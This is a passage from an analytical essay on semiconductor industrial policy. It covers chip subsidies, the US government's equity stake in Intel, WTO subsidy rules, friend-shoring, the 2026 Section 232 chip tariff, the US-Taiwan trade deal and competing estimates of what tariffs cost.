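Even a useful subsidy can become wasteful if it outlives its purpose. Rockwell (2023) argues in *Say hello to industrial policy, but never goodbye* that American industrial policy almost always does. Companies that receive help rarely give it up, and they can afford lobbyists, while the consumers and taxpayers who pay for it hardly notice. Support for a struggling industry then becomes "a kind of permanent corporate welfare plan".

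Rockwell's best example is shipping. The Jones Act of 1920 reserves routes between American ports for ships that Americans build and crew. He cites an OECD estimate that the law costs the economy up to $135 billion a year. The ships are so expensive that owners keep them too long, and two-thirds are more than 30 years old. The law's defenders appeal to national security, yet the military has had to rely on foreign-flagged ships in major operations. This is a serious warning for chip policy, which is also justified by national security.

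For steel, Rockwell compares 2017, the year before President Trump's first tariffs, with 2022. Output was 82 million tons in both years, while jobs in steel mills fell from 80,600 to 75,000. He also cites an estimate that George W. Bush's 2002 steel tariffs eliminated between 50,000 and 197,000 jobs in other industries. His longer comparison is weaker evidence. Steel jobs fell from 609,000 in 1974 to 102,000 in 2013, but mills learned to make steel with far fewer workers and would have cut jobs under any policy.

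Rockwell admits that nobody knows what would have happened without the support. He asks whether the tens of billions spent on carmakers were a fair price for preventing the industry's collapse in 2009, and leaves the question open. He treats chips as a partial exception, writing that few trade partners complain about the CHIPS Act itself because they remember the shortage, which the Biden administration estimated cost the American economy $240 billion. They objected much more to the Inflation Reduction Act. This is some evidence against a destructive race, although governments preparing their own chip subsidies also have little reason to complain.

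His claim that all the earlier programmes survive "in one form or another" is too strong. By his own account, the textile quotas ended in 2005 and Bush's steel tariffs lasted two years. The government sold its last shares in General Motors in 2013. Most of the programmes on his list that have survived rely on tariffs, quotas or closed markets, which cost the treasury nothing and so never come up in a budget debate. A grant for building a fab, by contrast, ends when the government has paid it, unless Congress votes for more.

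SEMATECH, which Capri praises, is a counterexample from the chip industry itself. Fourteen American chipmakers founded the research consortium in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japan, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. In 1994 the members decided to give up federal funding, which ended in 1996. By then American companies had regained the lead in world sales. SEMATECH's contribution to that recovery is hard to measure, because Washington had also pressed Japan into a trade agreement, Korean companies had undercut Japanese memory makers, and Intel had moved into processors. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that members cut their own research spending by about 9%, probably because they stopped duplicating one another's work.

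SEMATECH shows that a chip subsidy can end, but the CHIPS Act will be much harder to end. SEMATECH paid for shared research and was small compared with the companies' own budgets, while the CHIPS Act pays for fabs, each with thousands of workers and a member of Congress who represents them. So far the signs support Rockwell, since Congress has already made the tax credit more generous. A better test will be whether Congress extends the deadline for new construction beyond the end of December 2026.

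### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025, the US government became a shareholder in Intel. Under the terms Intel announced, the government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money consisted of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Fortune (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's justification, "We should get an equity stake for our money", and links the idea to the government's "golden share" in US Steel and its investment in the mining company MP Materials.

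The deal made government support for Intel less generous but longer-lasting. Intel had to give up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion at the time, more than the government paid. Unlike a grant, the government's shareholding has no end date. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits, a change Intel said would "create permanency of capital".

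One clause gives Intel a reason to stay in the foundry business. If its ownership of that business falls below 51%, the government may buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, values the government's existing shares at about $24 billion, or $55 each, on 6 November 2026. At that price, the roughly 220 million extra shares would be worth nearly $8 billion more than the government paid for them. Intel's other shareholders would bear that cost if the company sold its fabs, even if the sale was sensible. Rockwell warned about this kind of attachment.

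Against his thesis, the government can sell shares more easily than it can repeal a tariff or the Jones Act. It has no board seat and must usually vote with Intel's board. It could also make a profit on its stake, which had been worth about $61 billion in June, though how much depends heavily on when it sells. Still, owning part of Intel may tempt the government to favour the company over TSMC and Samsung, whose American fabs it also subsidises.

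Court papers suggest that Intel had little choice. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and hinted that official goodwill could help it, for instance with customers. Board minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, accuses the board of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won improvements, such as the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear Paisner's case on 10 December. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) covered an investor's suit over the sale in March.

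The episode could make the subsidy race more expensive for Washington. A company deciding where to build now has to allow for the chance that the US government will demand something in return for a grant after construction has begun. It will discount American promises accordingly, and Washington may have to offer more to make up the difference.

### Waste or shared benefit

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026), by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to determine whether chip subsidies benefit other countries. It combines a history of the industry with a count of subsidies and an economic model of foundry costs. For the count, they searched Global Trade Alert's records with software and checked the results by hand, finding 58 chip policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. The model uses 17,089 survey responses about the prices that chip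 designers paid foundries between 2004 and 2019.

The model measures learning by doing, the tendency of costs to fall as a manufacturer gains experience. In simplified form, a foundry's experience with a given process is

experience = own output + 0.18 × own output of other processes + 0.14 × other countries' output of the same process

and its cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.364. Each doubling of experience therefore cuts costs by about 22%. A wafer from a foreign foundry teaches about a seventh as much as one of the foundry's own, but there are many more foreign wafers. If the rest of the world has already made 700 units, a newcomer starts as if it had made about 97 itself.

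A subsidy that raises output in one country should then reduce costs in others too. Rival foundries may still lose sales, but chip designers everywhere can gain from lower prices. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that competition in subsidies could become a "race to the top", as in the right-hand column of the game. Their estimates allow for such a race, but they have not yet simulated one.

The spillover estimate depends on a pattern in prices. Foundries that adopted a process late, such as China's at 90 nanometres, charged less from the start than the pioneers in Taiwan and Japan had. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this partly to knowledge that spread through shared customers, equipment makers and licensing. Their model allows for wages and steady subsidies, but they concede they cannot rule out extra Chinese subsidies in the early years of production. The same pattern appears in other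 countries and processes, so such subsidies are less likely to be the general explanation. Better and cheaper machines could also produce the pattern, even if foundries learned nothing from one another.

The data end before the tightest export controls on China, and the spillovers depend on companies being free to share what they know. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Subsidies by allied countries are therefore more likely to produce shared benefits than a contest between the United States and China, in which each tries to keep its knowledge from the other.

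Goldberg and colleagues also conclude that China's subsidies are not unusual for the size of its economy. By their count, Korea spent $51 per $1,000 of one year's GDP over the period and China $42. But the Korean figure depends heavily on one entry, which accounts for $72 billion of the total of about $77 billion. The entry is listed as the Korean New Deal, the name of a broad programme of digital and green investment. Without it, Korea's figure would be below $5. The price model supports the conclusion better. After allowing for wages, quality and experience, it estimates that production costs are lower than Taiwan's by 6.3% in China, 6.6% in Korea and 6.8% in Japan. Goldberg and colleagues attribute these gaps to subsidies.

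In *The Right Response to China's Electric-Vehicle Subsidies*, Gernot Wagner and Shang-Jin Wei defend subsidy races on other grounds. They prefer subsidy races to tariff wars because subsidies make clean cars cheaper, while tariffs make them more expensive. The environmental argument does not apply to chips, but the price argument does.

### What WTO rules allow

The WTO's subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic rather than imported goods. Governments may give most other subsidies to particular companies or industries, but another member can challenge them at the WTO if they harm its interests, for example by taking sales from its producers. If the subsidized imports injure its own industry, it can instead impose a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets the subsidy.

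A grant for building a fab in Arizona does not require the company to export or to buy American machines, so it can be challenged under WTO rules but is not banned. Local-content rules are riskier. Rockwell reports that in October 2022 the EU identified nine provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act that it believed broke WTO rules. Europe may now face a similar complaint, since Global Trade Alert (2026) lists a local-content incentive among the measures in Chips Act 2.0.

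WTO rules do little to restrain the subsidy race. A complainant has to prove harm, which is difficult before a subsidised fab has sold anything, and most governments with reason to complain also pay subsidies. Countervailing duties work badly because most chips cross borders inside phones, cars and servers. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Grossman and Sykes (2025), in *International Discipline of Government Subsidies*, note a widespread view that the rules are inadequate and that governments often ignore them. The Hinrich Foundation's *Rethinking international rules on subsidies* (2024) recommends a Council on Foreign Relations report on how to reform them.

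Retaliation can also make matters worse, because countervailing duties or matching subsidies may escalate into what the IMF's *Back to Basics* (2023) calls "subsidy wars". The United States and the EU fought over aid to Boeing and Airbus for 17 years. Both won rulings at the WTO and imposed tariffs on a total of $11.5 billion of each other's exports before agreeing to a truce in 2021.

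## Friend-shoring, tariffs and the division of world trade

In his November 2022 article, Harput found that American officials used "friend-shoring" to mean two different policies. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, wanted supply chains among a group of friendly countries. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, preferred production in America and said that what could not be made there "ought to be on our allied shores". For chips, she asked for production at home, "not friend-shoring".

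Yellen's and Raimondo's definitions have very different implications for leading-edge chips. Taiwan is a friend, so by Yellen's definition American companies already buy from the right place. China might attack or blockade Taiwan, however, and the remedy would be to spread purchases over several allies. By Raimondo's definition, the fabs have to come to America, which would hurt Taiwan.

### Harput's four objections

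Harput first objects that nobody has identified a market failure for friend-shoring to fix. Companies lose money when supplies stop, so they already have a reason to guard against disruptions, and a government that overrides them ought to show that it sees the risks better. He takes this point from the Princeton economist Gene Grossman and cites a paper by Grossman and two co-authors in support.

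The paper supports him only in part. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, modelled companies that need one critical input and can buy it at home, abroad or in both places. The foreign supplier is cheaper, but a country-wide shock is more likely to cut it off, and every extra supplier costs money to set up. They find three reasons why companies may choose badly from the country's point of view:

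- Companies ignore most of what customers lose when a product disappears, so they spend too little on backup suppliers.
- They also look forward to taking sales from competitors whose supplies have failed, so they spend too much.
- They charge more than their production costs, so customers buy too little even in normal times.

Under the textbook assumption about demand, the first two effects cancel out. If the government can't correct the third directly, it should subsidise backup suppliers. Grossman and colleagues add in the working-paper version that this is better than promoting either reshoring or offshoring. But if customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, as they do for many consumer goods, companies may already be spending too much on resilience. A subsidy for home production may then make sense if the two countries are about equally risky and differ greatly in cost.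 So market failures exist, but the right policy depends on details of demand that officials can hardly observe. Harput's case is stronger on this second point than on the first.

The best reply is that companies do not bear the full cost of a war or blockade. Suppose a second source of chips costs a company 1 a year, and a blockade, which has a 5% chance of happening each year, would cost it 10 in profit. The expected loss is 0.5, so the company won't pay for a second source. If the blockade would also cost its customers and workers 30, the expected loss to the country is 2, and the second source is worth having. This justifies some intervention, but nobody knows the real probability, so we can't tell how much.

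A blockade is also a deliberate decision, whereas shocks in the model are random. Grossman and colleagues mention 1976 work by Jagdish Bhagwati and T.N. Srinivasan in which the risk of a disruption depends on the volume of trade. Each company's purchases can then raise the risk for everyone, and a tariff makes companies take that into account. This is a real market failure, but it fits purchases from China better than purchases from Taiwan, because buying from Taiwan lowers the risk if the silicon shield works at all.

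Friendly suppliers can fail too. Harput's example is the 2022 baby formula shortage in the United States, when a disruption at one American factory emptied shelves. Because the factory was domestic, the example illustrates the risks of reshoring and of relying on a few producers better than the risk of relying on allies. The government responded to the shortage by flying in formula from Europe and Australia. Japan's 2019 decision to tighten controls on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea supports Harput's point better, since both countries are American allies. Still, unrelated failures are easier to guard against than a rival's embargo. If two allied suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, both will fail in the same year only once in 400 years on average.

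Harput also doubts that subsidies can pay for the move. He writes that the CHIPS Act looks impressive until one realises that a single efficient fab "runs into millions of dollars". He presumably meant billions, since a leading-edge fab costs about $20 billion and the Act's whole $52.7 billion would buy fewer than three. He adds that a $2.2 billion Japanese programme paid an average of only $15 million to bring production home from China. But by Harput's own test, a government only has to cover the extra cost over the factory's life, and on the more favourable estimates for Arizona, the grant and the tax credit already do.

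His last objection is that allies may not agree on the threat. He thinks agreement was easier during the Cold War because the danger seemed imminent. The evidence since 2022 is mixed. Japan and the Netherlands followed Washington in restricting exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2023, but allies agree much less about where fabs should go, because each wants some.

### Companies caught in the middle

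Companies with plants in China have more to lose from friend-shoring than most. In his August 2022 article for the Hinrich Foundation, Capri wrote that the "in-China-for-China" strategy of selling older chips there had helped these companies avoid American export controls and protect their most valuable technology from competitors. He feared that once China had its own suppliers, they would be "pincered" between Washington's restrictions and Beijing's reprisals.

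In May 2023 China punished one American chipmaker, Micron, by barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying its chips. Micron had no CHIPS Act award at the time, and the ban followed the US export controls of October 2022, so it was more likely a response to the controls than to the subsidies.

Solidigm, a subsidiary of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, to make NAND, the memory that stores data in phones and servers. According to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, SK Hynix wanted to expand its plant in Dalian, China, and use revenue from NAND sales to help pay for the New York plants. The expansion required American machines, but Washington has not granted export licences for them, and Solidigm has now dropped the New York plants. Solidigm had also postponed its stock market listing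 in October because of volatile markets, so the licences may not be the whole explanation. The case is still awkward for American policy, because restrictions on exports to China seem to have lost the United States one of its larger reshoring projects.

### From carrots to sticks

Harput noticed that Western governments were mostly using "carrots", and predicted that voters worried about the cost of living might force them to use "sticks". On 14 January 2026, President Trump ordered a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. This law lets a president restrict imports that the Commerce Department has found to threaten national security, without proof that they harm an American industry.

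The tariff applies only to logic chips, and products containing them, that fall within two narrow ranges of processing performance and memory bandwidth. White & Case infers in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the targets are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, two AI processors that Washington had just decided to let China buy. The chips are made abroad, enter the United States for a security test, and go on to China if they receive an export licence. Trump had said that the government should get 25% of such sales, and the tariff collects that share at the border. It is in effect a fee on exports to China and gives companies no reason to build fabs in the United States.

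Most chips for use in the United States avoid the tariff. Importers can claim exceptions for data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, industry and the public sector. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid hardly any of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

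The main pressure on companies comes from the threat of a broader tariff. The January order allowed for one, with concessions for companies that invest in American chip production. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that a review of the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but that the Commerce Department had still not published it in late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that a broad tariff was coming and would spare companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In December, after the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Trump again threatened companies without American plants with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

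Harput correctly predicted that Washington would turn to trade barriers, but he expected voters to make it give up on incentives first. Congress instead raised the investment tax credit only months before the tariff. He also expected the barriers to target "unfriendly" economies, but the threats have fallen heavily on Taiwan and South Korea, both US partners.

Peng (2025), in *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash*, compares the tariff threats with a precedent from the 1980s, when Washington used the prospect of antidumping duties to push Japan into the 1986 chip agreement. Japan gave way largely because its chipmakers depended on American customers. TSMC's American customers depend on it at least as much as it depends on them.

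### The agreement with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal on 15 January 2026, the day the tariff took effect. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary of the Commerce Department's fact sheet, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, Washington would cap its "reciprocal" tariff, the general duty it charged on most Taiwanese goods, at 15%.

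Under separate terms for chips, a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States could import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during the approved construction period, and would pay a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the fab was complete, the duty-free quota would fall to 1.5 times the new capacity.

Suppose a company sells 4 million chips a year in the United States at $100 each and plans an American fab that can make 1 million. Suppose also that Washington has imposed a 25% tariff on all chips, and that the reduced rate is 10% both before and after the fab opens.

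| | No American fab | Fab under construction | Fab complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
| Imported from Taiwan | 4 million | 4 million | 3 million |
| Duty-free imports | 0 | 2.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Imports that pay duty | 4 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Duty per year | $100 million | $15 million | $15 million |

The company saves $85 million a year as soon as construction begins. When the fab opens, the quota shrinks by the fab's output, so the total the company can sell duty-free stays at 2.5 million. To avoid duty altogether, it would need American capacity equal to 40% of its American sales.

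Lutnick has also said he wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. The two percentages measure different things, and the match may be a coincidence. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called Lutnick's goal unrealistic and said the most advanced processes must start in Taiwan. In Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026), she describes the deal as "an extension and expansion" of Taiwan's industry rather than its relocation.

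The investment has moved faster than the tariffs. TSMC's Arizona plans alone exceed $250 billion, although $165 billion of that predates the deal. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, reported for Fox Business that TSMC's chief executive himself had announced the extra $100 billion in the disputed total of $365 billion.

The quotas are of little use until Washington imposes a broad chip tariff. As TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) explains, the reciprocal tariff lost its legal basis. In July Washington replaced it with duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) puts the rate for certain Taiwanese goods at 10%, below the 15% cap. But Cheng warned in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate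 not final* (2026) that the final rate would depend on a second inquiry, into excess manufacturing capacity.

In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative ruled against 14 economies, including South Korea, in its excess-capacity inquiries (USTR, 2026). Lee reports a proposed duty of up to 25% on South Korean goods. Washington attributes the problem partly to Samsung and SK Hynix, citing their dominance in memory chips. But the duty would apply to other Korean exports and not to chips, because products already subject to Section 232 are exempt, according to 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

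### Is a tariff on a friend friend-shoring?

The Taiwanese agreement is not friend-shoring by Yellen's definition. Friend-shoring should lead American companies to choose allies over rivals, but the agreement's quotas encourage them to buy from the United States even when an ally could supply them. The agreement offers no extra quota for capacity in Japan or Germany, although a TSMC fab in either country would also reduce dependence on Taiwan. Washington's 15% tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, similarly favors the United States. It covers all countries, with exemptions for chip companies that invest in the United States, according to *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026).

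The EU, Japan and South Korea have negotiated 15% caps on chip tariffs and China has no such cap, so friends still get better terms than rivals. But the only chip tariff that Washington has imposed under Section 232 accompanies a decision to sell China more advanced processors, which is hard to describe as friend-shoring.

Peng doubts that tariffs determine where companies build fabs. Nearly all of TSMC's major customers are American, and they want production outside Taiwan to reduce their own risk. TSMC turned down generous offers from Qatar and other Middle Eastern countries, where it had no important customers. Goodwill in Washington might also protect it from an antitrust case. CFR, however, attributes the increase in TSMC's pledge to $165 billion largely to the threat of tariffs. Peng's reasons explain why TSMC wants to be in the United States, but its customers had worried about Taiwan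 for years before the pledge grew so quickly. The tariff threat and the AI boom explain the timing better.

### What tariffs and trade blocs might cost

Most published estimates of the cost of chip tariffs come from organisations with a stake in the subject. ITIF, a think tank whose donors include technology companies, published *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, published *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*. Stan reports a third estimate, by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large data-centre operators.

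| Estimate | Tariff | Imports counted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25% on all chips | $48 billion | Growth lower by 0.19 points in the first year and 0.60 in the tenth |
| American Action Forum | 25%, no exemptions | $241 billion | $31 billion a year |
| American Action Forum | 25%, after trade deals and exemptions | $241 billion | About $4 billion to $8 billion a year |
| Industry association, in Stan | 25% on chips for data centres | – | $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs |

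ITIF's figure is probably too high for the tariff it describes. ITIF calculates that the tariff would raise prices by 22.6% and cut purchases of imported chips by 26%, or $12.5 billion. It compares this with a $396 billion stock of computing and communications equipment, and assumes that each 1% fall in that stock reduces GDP by 0.06%. But it derives the $396 billion from equipment in manufacturing alone, and then applies the result to the GDP of the whole economy. As a result, a $12.5 billion fall in purchases reduces output by about $58 billion in the first year, more than four times the fall in purchases. A larger stock would reduce the estimated loss proportionally. However, ITIF's $48 billion figure for chip imports leaves out most chips that arrive inside servers and phones, which lowers its estimate.

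The American Action Forum uses a much broader import figure, which includes related components. It assumes that half of Taiwan's chips enter duty-free and that the rest face a 10% tariff. Its lower estimates treat the January tariff as a general one with many exemptions, when it applies to only a couple of products, so they are a better guide to what a broad tariff would cost if Washington honoured its trade deals.

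The industry association's $90 billion figure is at least the right order of magnitude. At the rate of the first half of 2026, a 25% duty on the processing units in Hsiao's figure would come to about $72 billion a year. The Treasury would receive that money, so the cost to data-centre operators and their customers would not be an equal loss to the country.

Harput's larger fear was that friend-shoring would become an excuse for "further fragmenting the world trading system". Estimates of the resulting losses vary even more. In 2023, IMF staff estimated that trade fragmentation would reduce world output by 0.2% to 7% in the long run, depending on how high the barriers rose and how easily companies could find new suppliers. In a 2022 WTO working paper, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modelled a split into Western and Eastern blocs, assigning countries by the similarity of their foreign policies.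 They found losses of up to 12% in some regions, with poorer countries losing most because they would learn less from the technology of richer ones. Both institutions exist partly to promote trade, though the paper's reasoning about technology resembles what Goldberg and colleagues found for foundries.

Chip trade has not divided as it does in these models. Taiwan's exports to the United States rose by 78% in 2025, to $198 billion, according to CFR, mostly because of chips and computing equipment. Meanwhile, Washington is allowing exports of some advanced processors to China for a fee and threatening allies with tariffs. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, Gundermann (2026) argues that the proposed tariffs on 14 major trading partners will hurt American efforts to reduce excess capacity worldwide. A model with free trade inside each bloc would leave out the cost of such tariffs and overstate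 the cost of a break with China that has so far been only partial.
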